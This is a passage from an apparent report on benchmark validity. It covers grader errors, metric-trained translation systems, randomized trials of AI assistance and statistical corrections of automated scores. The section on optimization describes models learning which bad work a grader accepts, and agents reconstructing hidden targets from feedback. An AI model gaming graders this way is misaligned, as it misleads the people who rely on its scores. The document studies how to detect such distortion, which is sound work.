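On the proof problems that Luong and colleagues used, Grok 4 Heavy scored 65 points lower on the new problems than on the public olympiad problems, while Gemini Deep Think scored only 8 points lower. Greater difficulty alone would not easily explain such different drops, which is a reason to suspect contamination, but six public problems are too few to measure how much it raised Grok 4 Heavy's score.

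Instead of replacing a question, researchers can change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the logic, so the difficulty should stay about the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants.

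The researchers wrote new originals, which the models are unlikely to have memorized. As expected, the models did about equally well on originals and variants. For the top 12 models, the two scores differed by at most 4.5 percentage points on a measure that requires four correct answers in a row. This is a useful baseline for contamination tests on older benchmarks because it suggests that scores can drop two or three points after rewording without any memorization.

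Models sometimes relied on familiar material. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a well-known version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

### Right once or right every time

Humanity's First Exam is mainly about consistency. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

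If a model answers one question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is the number of ways to choose four from *c*, divided by the 15 ways to choose four from six. The chance is 1 with six correct answers, but 5/15, or one third, with five. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers therefore gets one third of the credit for that family.

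| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models average 96.9% on single tries and 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. If their mistakes were random, the stricter score would be about 60%. It is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions, which a model tends to get wrong every time.

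The stricter measure also widens the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries must succeed. Refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

A single-try score of 97% can be an accurate average. It misleads only readers who assume it means the model will get simple things right every time, for instance in an automated process with no person to catch mistakes.

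These results do not show how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that had caused at least one failure in a group of earlier models. Most of the models in the final test came out later, but they still faced questions chosen to be hard for AI. On the original questions in the final set, individual people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' single-try scores. The researchers did not test people on repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

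Choosing questions that models fail also selects faulty questions, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. Kelly and colleagues had 251 question families left after removing those that people found too hard. A quality review then removed 115 (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and unreliable grading.

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that only about 3% might have been acceptable, so the grader probably rarely failed a correct answer. The researchers report no similar review of the passes, so some wrong answers could have passed.

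### Why optimization favors false passes

All automated graders make mistakes, and these mistakes matter more when someone uses the grader to improve the system. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work, and its mistakes are random. A system gets up to ten attempts at a task and submits the first one that the grader passes. The table compares this with a single attempt, both for a task where a fifth of the system's attempts are good and for a task where none are.

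| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Manageable task** | | |
| Grader passes the work | 26% | 95% |
| Work is good | 20% | 66% |
| Signed gap | +6 points | +29 points |
| **Task beyond the system** | | |
| Grader passes the work | 10% | 65% |
| Work is good | 0% | 0% |
| Signed gap | +10 points | +65 points |

When the grader wrongly fails a good attempt, the system tries again, so false fails almost disappear from the final results. But the system submits any bad attempt that the grader wrongly passes, so false passes accumulate with repeated selection.

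On the task the system can manage, the share of good work rises from 20% to 66%, but the automated score rises faster. On the task the system can't do, none of the increase in score reflects better work. Optimization is therefore most misleading on the hardest tasks, where the system produces little good work.

Training has a similar effect, since it strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. It can be worse than simple selection, because a model may learn which kinds of bad work the grader accepts. This could have happened in the patent study, where feedback from a model judge raised that judge's own scores. An agent can also tune its work to the grader within a single run. Shao and colleagues note that EdgeBench's developers saw agents use feedback to reconstruct hidden targets.

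### Translation systems trained on the metrics

Machine translation is a good place to look for this effect because WMT, a yearly conference on the subject, ranks the same systems by automated scores and by human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. For most languages, the automated ranking combined two model judges with three metrics, which are smaller models trained to predict human ratings. People then rated about 20 entries in each of 16 language pairs. For 14 pairs, they marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100.

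Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automated ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs. Human raters put it statistically level with the best entry in only two of those 15, English to Italian and English to Korean. The raters judged Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall. The table compares the two systems on six translations from English. In the automated ranking, 1 is best.

| Translation into | Automated: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Automated: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
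|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain the difference. Its developers rewarded it for high scores from two automated graders. One was a larger version of a metric in the WMT ranking, and the other used a judging method related to the one WMT's model judges used. WMT had included the model judges partly to avoid favoring systems that choose among several translations by their metric scores. Some participants then used the same judging method to train their systems.

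Before the human results were available, the organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automated ranking might favor systems that generate several translations and use automated scores to choose one. Other systems also ranked lower when people rated them, including some whose developers had used metrics in training or to select translations.

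This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because nobody entered the same system without the metric training, and that version might have done even worse with human raters. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in ten language pairs among entries that followed WMT's limits on training data. Training on the metrics may well have improved its translations but raised its automated scores by more, as in the manageable task above.

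The largest difference between the rankings, which was for Egyptian Arabic, probably has another cause. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automated ranking, but people gave it 3.2 out of 100, and they scored three other systems with good automated ranks below 4. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Metrics tend to miss this error because many do not account for the requested language.

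Human ratings of translations are uncertain too. Where raters scored the same set of passages, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, compared with 0.69 for Icelandic. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that included them, and for Chinese, ten systems scored higher than the human translator. For Icelandic, raters scored Shy-hunyuan-MT 14 points below Gemini, although its automated rank was better. This result is more convincing because the raters agreed more closely and put the human translation first.

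WMT also used the automated ranking to decide which systems people would rate. If the metrics undervalued a system, people might never have rated it, and the error would have gone unnoticed. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all submitted systems except any that were obviously bad.

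## Comparing benchmark scores with results in real use

A benchmark can grade every answer correctly and still predict poorly how well a system works in real use. The job may include work that the benchmark doesn't test, and people may struggle to get good results from a system that does well on its own.

Three randomized trials and a benchmark of paid freelance work show how large these effects can be. The trials compare people who have the system with people who don't, while a benchmark score describes the system alone. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly adds nothing for people who would have found the answers anyway.

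### Experienced developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes another developer asked for in review.

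The developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterward they thought it had shortened them by 20%.

At about that time, leading models were passing 70% to 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suspected that generous grading explained part of the contrast between those scores and the slowdown in the trial, since none of the AI patches it reviewed from the same projects was ready to merge. But its estimates suggest another cause as well. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of those patches, on tasks that had originally taken 78 minutes. If developers had only had to fix the patches, they would have saved time even though every patch was faulty. To end up 19% slower, they would have had to spend about 50 more minutes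 per task writing instructions, waiting and reading the output. This is only a rough illustration, because the patches came from an agent working alone and the developers in the trial worked alongside the AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where developers worked on large, mature projects they knew very well and had to meet high standards. The result therefore provides little evidence about beginners or new projects, and the models tested were from early 2025.

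METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). In February 2026, METR called these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

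The second trial therefore missed many of the tasks developers expected AI to help with most, so the true saving is probably larger. METR now thinks AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it can't say by how much.

METR's other evidence relies on people's own estimates or on strong assumptions. In its survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave lower estimates than any other group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, which had reported merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as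 the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with the calculation.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, including one about a sudden, severe headache. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

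The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In another test, they replaced the participants with a language model, which played the patient and asked one of the three models for advice.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

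People without an assigned model chose an action about as well as people with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of them did so.

Correct answers were lost at two stages of the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Users left important information out of their first message in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. An even larger loss came after the models replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then put in their answers, 39% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

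The scoring may exaggerate the drop for conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. This rule favors longer answers, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. Answer length can't explain the drop for courses of action, because everyone had to choose exactly one.

Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

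The simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people would do. Their results on a scenario weakly predicted which action real people chose and did not predict whether people would name a relevant condition. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer could not have predicted from either test how badly people would do.

The main problem here was communication between person and model, not faulty grading of what the model knew. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out an illness, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms differently.

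### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance on tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

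The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The same generation of models had done much better on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their results on tests of laboratory protocols, virology and DNA cloning, and they cite earlier work in which leading models outscored experts on similar tests.

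The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the data are consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but probably not a transformative one.

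There are several possible reasons why strong test scores brought so little benefit:

- **Different tasks.** A written test can't measure manual skills such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource.
- **Difficulty using the models.** The written tests pose questions in an expert's terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.
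- **Errors by the models.** They often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The trial can't show how much each of these contributed. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters that block biology questions were not the cause. The results are for models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial.

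### Freelance projects and GDPval

In October 2025, two benchmarks of professional work gave very different results for the same generation of AI, even though people graded both. On GDPval, the best model won or tied almost half of its comparisons with professionals. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

The index has 240 projects, most of them past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each comes with a brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished product. Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether the AI's meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and would be acceptable to a reasonable client.

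GPT-5 took both tests. The table draws on a comparison of the benchmarks by Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical products | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| What graders decide | Whether a client would accept the AI's product in place of the human one | Which product is better, or whether they tie |
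| GPT-5's score | 1.7% | 39% |

Task length alone could, in theory, produce this contrast. The freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. If GPT-5 had a 39% chance of completing each seven-hour stretch of a project, and had to complete every stretch to succeed, it would complete 0.39⁴, or about 2.3%, of the projects.

But in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that newer models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects in the index got longer, whereas the same reasoning implies that they should fall. AI still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but it took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

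The type of product is a better explanation. Most of the successes in 2025 involved audio, images, writing or collecting data. In a review of about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Brand and Burnham add that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. These limits can't explain much of the contrast, because the top score in February 2026 was still about 4%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even after the developers had extended the time and added software.

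Judging work by whether a client would accept it could lower or raise scores. One serious fault can get a whole project rejected. For example, a client will reject a video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, however good those seconds are. But experts found most of the GPT-5 work that lost comparisons on GDPval usable. If GDPval's graders had asked only whether a client would accept the work, GPT-5 might have scored higher than 39%, which would make the contrast larger.

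The human grading may also have been too strict, although none of these explanations requires a grading error. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement is weak evidence of accurate grading because almost every product failed. The researchers say they audited all the products marked as successes, but that wouldn't reveal good work marked as a failure. If 2% of the recorded failures had been acceptable, the best score would have been about 4.5% instead of 2.5%. That error would be large relative to the score, but far too small to explain the difference from GDPval.

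### An automated grader for the same projects

The Center for AI Safety also tested replacing the human evaluators with a model judge. The judge is an agent that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers set its pass threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators', then tried it on two new models.

| Models | People | Automated judge | Signed gap |
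|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | +12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | +10 points |

This is a clear case of the distortion METR suspected, since people and the judge applied the same standard to the same projects. The gap is close to zero for the earlier models only because the developers tuned the judge to reduce it, and the tuning did not carry over to newer models.

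A judge can miss flaws in a 3D file. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a convincing picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A grader would have to open and inspect the 3D file to notice. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did.

### Current models on real work

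Scores on the index have risen quickly, from 2.5% in 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 score therefore doesn't show what current AI can do. Not all of the rise comes from better models, because by July the agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their work.

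Epoch AI has tested current models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the rubric points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two results are compatible, because a piece of work can earn most of a rubric's points and still have a fault that makes it unacceptable.

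## How to design an expert comparison that detects distortion

Researchers need to decide what to ask the experts before they think about samples or statistics, because the findings depend on what they ask.

### Choosing the question

Experts can judge whether a piece of work is correct, whether they would use it, or whether it is better than a colleague's. First Proof's referees mainly judged correctness, METR's maintainers decided whether to accept a patch, and GDPval's professionals compared two pieces of work. These judgments can differ, since a correct proof may be unpublishable and a report may be usable even if a colleague's is better.

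The question put to experts should match what readers take the score to mean. If readers take 60% to be the share of work that is ready to use, experts should say whether they would use each piece of work. Asking separately whether the work is correct can help show how much of the gap between the score and the experts' judgments better checks could close.

Researchers should write the question down before grading starts, with a few borderline examples, because otherwise each expert will apply a different standard. They should usually withhold the model judge's scoring instructions from the experts. Experts who follow the judge's rubric can show whether the judge applies it properly, but they will probably overlook whatever the rubric leaves out.

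### Sampling both passes and failures

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), whose published data are unusually complete, shows why the sample matters. It tests agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to databases, web services and other software. A scripted grader checks whether the agent produced the effects the task requires, such as fetching a year of share prices, and doesn't compare its final answer with a reference. Annotators reviewed all 750 results of one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and gave 975 verdicts because some results had more than one reviewer.

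| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| Grader fails | 230 | 231 | 461 |
| Total | 718 | 257 | 975 |

The automated score is 52.7% and the human score is 73.6%, a signed gap of −20.9 points. The grader and the annotators agreed on 73.7% of verdicts.

If the annotators had reviewed only the passes, they would have found 26 false ones and concluded that the grader was 2.7 points too generous, when it was too harsh overall. If they had reviewed only the failures, they would have raised the score to 76.3%, above the human score.

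The grader is strict partly because the benchmark keeps conditions equal by replaying recorded responses from the outside services instead of contacting them live. An agent that makes a call missing from the recording gets an error, even if the call would have worked live. Kamiński and colleagues therefore describe their scores as lower bounds on what models can do.

A random sample of all runs is the simplest design. Researchers can also sample passes and failures at different rates, as long as they weight the results afterward:

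signed gap = (share passed × share of passes that experts reject) − (share failed × share of failures that experts accept)

For DynamicMCPBench, this is 0.527 × 0.051 − 0.473 × 0.499, which again gives −0.209.

Letting model judges choose which cases people review is risky. Kamiński and colleagues had four model judges re-examine 4,500 failed checks from their benchmark, and each judge would have overturned only 5% to 6% of them. People overturned half of the failed runs they reviewed. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a run can include several checks and the judges were told to uphold a failure unless the evidence against it was clear. Still, if people had reviewed only the cases the judges flagged, they could have missed many of the runs they overturned.

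### Hiding the source and the verdict

Experts should not know whether a person or an AI system produced the work, because they may hold one to a stricter standard. Removing names is often not enough, as GDPval's graders could sometimes recognize a model from its style. Researchers can ask the experts afterward to guess the source of each item, then report how often the guesses were right.

Seeing the automated verdict can influence experts even more directly, and it may have influenced Rosset and colleagues' annotators, who were shown it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product and film recommendations, lists this problem among its weaknesses because its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict. DynamicMCPBench's annotators apparently had to say whether they agreed with the grader, so they probably saw its verdict too. If it influenced them,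 the real gap is probably larger than 20.9 points.

A grader's evidence can also help experts notice something they missed. To get this benefit without losing the independent judgment, researchers can collect a blind verdict first, then show the experts the evidence, collect a second verdict, and publish both.

### Mixing in human-made controls

Human work that has already proved acceptable in practice shows how strict the experts are, as the merged patches did in METR's study.

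*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, includes this kind of comparison. For each of 15 cases, the researchers selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by an AI system alone. Three reviewers marked every solution without knowing its source. The case's writer also marked the solutions, but the researchers excluded those marks when measuring agreement because the writer knew the intended solution.

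Controls are most informative when they go through the same process as the AI's work, which METR's human patches did not. Including some work with known faults is also useful. If experts accept, say, a fifth of it, they probably also accept some faulty AI work, and their verdicts need as much scrutiny as the grader's.

### Using two raters and settling disagreements

Even random mistakes by experts distort a success rate. Suppose 20% of the work is good and each expert misjudges 10% of both the good and the bad work. A single expert would pass 26% of all the work (18% good and 8% bad).

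Now suppose two experts judge every case and a third decides when they disagree. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the pass rate falls to about 22%. The third expert has to read only 18% of the cases. This works if the experts make their mistakes independently, so each should record a verdict before discussing the case.

Those initial verdicts also show how well experts agree with each other, which readers can easily mistake for agreement with the grader. The abstract of *DynamicMCPBench* cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 to confirm that its scoring is reliable, but that number measures agreement among the annotators about the grader's verdicts. Chance-corrected agreement between the grader and the annotators, calculated from the table above, is only about 0.51.

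The number of experts matters as well as the number of cases. Suppose some experts are stricter than others, so their pass rates for the same work typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. A panel of four would then have a margin of error of about 10 points, however many cases they graded. A study that relies on one attorney or four maintainers has this problem.

### Reporting the gap and its uncertainty

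If *D* is the share of cases on which the grader and the experts disagree, *G* is the signed gap and *n* is the number of independent cases, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √((*D* − *G*²) / *n*)

In DynamicMCPBench, *D* is 0.263 and *G* is −0.209. A margin of about 3.3 points is more realistic than the 2.9 points that 975 independent cases would give, because the 975 verdicts cover only 750 results.

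The formula also gives the sample size for a new study. At this level of disagreement, researchers need about 85 cases with both an automated and an expert verdict for a margin of 10 points, about 340 for a margin of 5, and about 2,100 for a margin of 2.

These numbers hold only if each case provides separate evidence. Ten runs of the same task don't, because one faulty check can affect all ten. A common remedy is to repeatedly draw whole groups of related cases at random and see how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for 65,704 pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers, drawing papers instead of individual pairs.

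Researchers also need to report the gap separately for each system because, as with the judges of mathematical proofs, a grader with fixed error rates can overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors cancel when the true success rate is:

false-pass rate / (false-pass rate + false-fail rate)

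With the error rates from DynamicMCPBench, an agent's score equals its true success rate at 24%. An agent that really succeeds 10% of the time would score 16%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 62%. The 24 models on the leaderboard score from 7% to 51%, so the weakest models' published scores may not be lower bounds on their true success rates. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only one model, so they can't tell whether the grader's strictness affects the ranking.

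Error rates can also differ between systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges underrate models stronger than themselves. It also found that they overrate weaker models, because judge and model often make the same mistake. It recommends checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

Once experts have measured a grader's errors, researchers can try to correct its scores on work that no expert has seen. The oldest method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two numbers:

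- Sensitivity is the share of good work that the grader passes, which is 488/718 = 0.680 in DynamicMCPBench.
- Specificity is the share of bad work that the grader fails, which is 231/257 = 0.899.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is then:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For DynamicMCPBench, the formula gives (0.527 + 0.899 − 1) / (0.680 + 0.899 − 1) = 0.426 / 0.579, or 73.6%. This matches the human score exactly because the error rates come from the same verdicts. The formula becomes useful when researchers apply those rates to new runs, but the corrected score can then be wrong.

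Suppose a second agent also succeeds 73.6% of the time but takes more unusual routes, so the grader passes only 55% of its successful runs. Its automated score would be 43%, about 10 points below the first agent's. Correcting that score with the first agent's error rates would estimate its success rate at 57%. The two equally good agents would then appear to be 17 points apart instead of 10, so the correction would make the comparison worse. This happens because the formula divides by 0.579, which enlarges any error in its assumptions.

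A real result from DynamicMCPBench should raise the same doubt. Hammer 2.1, the weakest model on single attempts, passed 10.1% of them. With the error rates measured on Qwen3.6-35B, the correction gives Hammer a true success rate of zero, which would mean that all its passes were false.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. By those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. The model judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true result.

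The correction also fails when the expert sample is too small or the grader gives only one verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three examples of one kind of error in its film data, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the automated grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula can recover those defects from the grader's verdicts.

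Fiedler recommends publishing each system's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and saying whether the systems share error rates. If the rates clearly differ, researchers should measure them separately or make a weaker claim.

### Correcting a score with a random subsample

A simpler method skips sensitivity and specificity. The grader scores every run, experts grade a random subsample, and researchers add the average difference:

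corrected score = automated score on all runs + average of (human − automated) in the subsample

For DynamicMCPBench, the average difference is +20.9 points, so an automated score of 52.7% again becomes 73.6%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many automated predictions with a few trusted labels. The correction works no matter why the grader makes mistakes or whether its error rates differ for good and bad work, but the subsample must come from the same system's runs on the same set of tasks.

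Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the new runs contain a different share of good work, provided the grader's error rates stay the same, whereas the average difference will be out of date. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the subsample is random. For a new benchmark study, drawing a random subsample for each system is usually easier than proving that error rates carry over, so prediction-powered inference, the simpler method, is the safer default.

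However, it doesn't always save expert time. The table shows how many expert-graded cases each method would need to estimate the true success rate within 5 points, given the error rates from DynamicMCPBench. These figures apply if the grader has scored enough runs to make its average practically exact.

| Method | Expert-graded cases |
|---|---|
| Add the average difference from a random subsample | 336 |
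| Ignore the grader and average the experts' verdicts | 298 |
| Give the grader's scores less weight | 221 |
| Sample more failures than passes | 190 |

The simple method needs more expert work than ignoring the grader, because this grader disagrees with people so often that it adds more noise than information. Chen and colleagues describe a refined version, PPI++, that multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight, where 1 gives the simple method and 0 ignores the grader. Here the best weight is about 0.45, which lowers the number of cases needed to 221.

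The sample in the last row is also based on what the experts have already found. They confirmed 95% of the grader's passes but only half of its failures, so checking a pass is unlikely to reveal much. A sample of about 62 passes and 128 failures, weighted as described earlier, would be enough. Researchers with a new grader wouldn't know these proportions in advance, but a small pilot study could estimate them.

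### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Some researchers want a yes-or-no answer to whether a model judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they compare how well the judge and that person match the others' labels.
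3. They calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. They subtract a small allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
5. They repeat this for each person and adjust for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

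A pass justifies using the model judge instead of recruiting another person from the same pool, but only for the kind of items it was tested on. In the German law study, two model judges passed when marking human-written solutions, which doesn't establish how well they mark AI-written ones.

Passing this test also doesn't show that the judge's average score is right. Suppose half of the work is good, and each person wrongly fails 20% of the good work and wrongly passes 20% of the bad work. These mistakes cancel out, so people's average pass rate will be 50%, which is correct. A judge that passes all the good work and 20% of the bad work makes mistakes in only one direction, so its pass rate will be 60%. It will agree with each person on 74% of cases, while any two people will agree on only 68%. With 100 items, this judge would very probably pass the test, although its average score is 10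 percentage points too high.

The procedure also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much the group's agreement changes. By default, a judge passes only if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and about 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people agree at least moderately better than chance, since otherwise a model has little shared judgment to match.

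### Testing whether the gap is small enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. A small study may fail to rule it out just because it is small, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the grader is accurate. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the gap is small. Researchers decide in advance on the largest gap they would tolerate, for example 5 points in either direction, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin.

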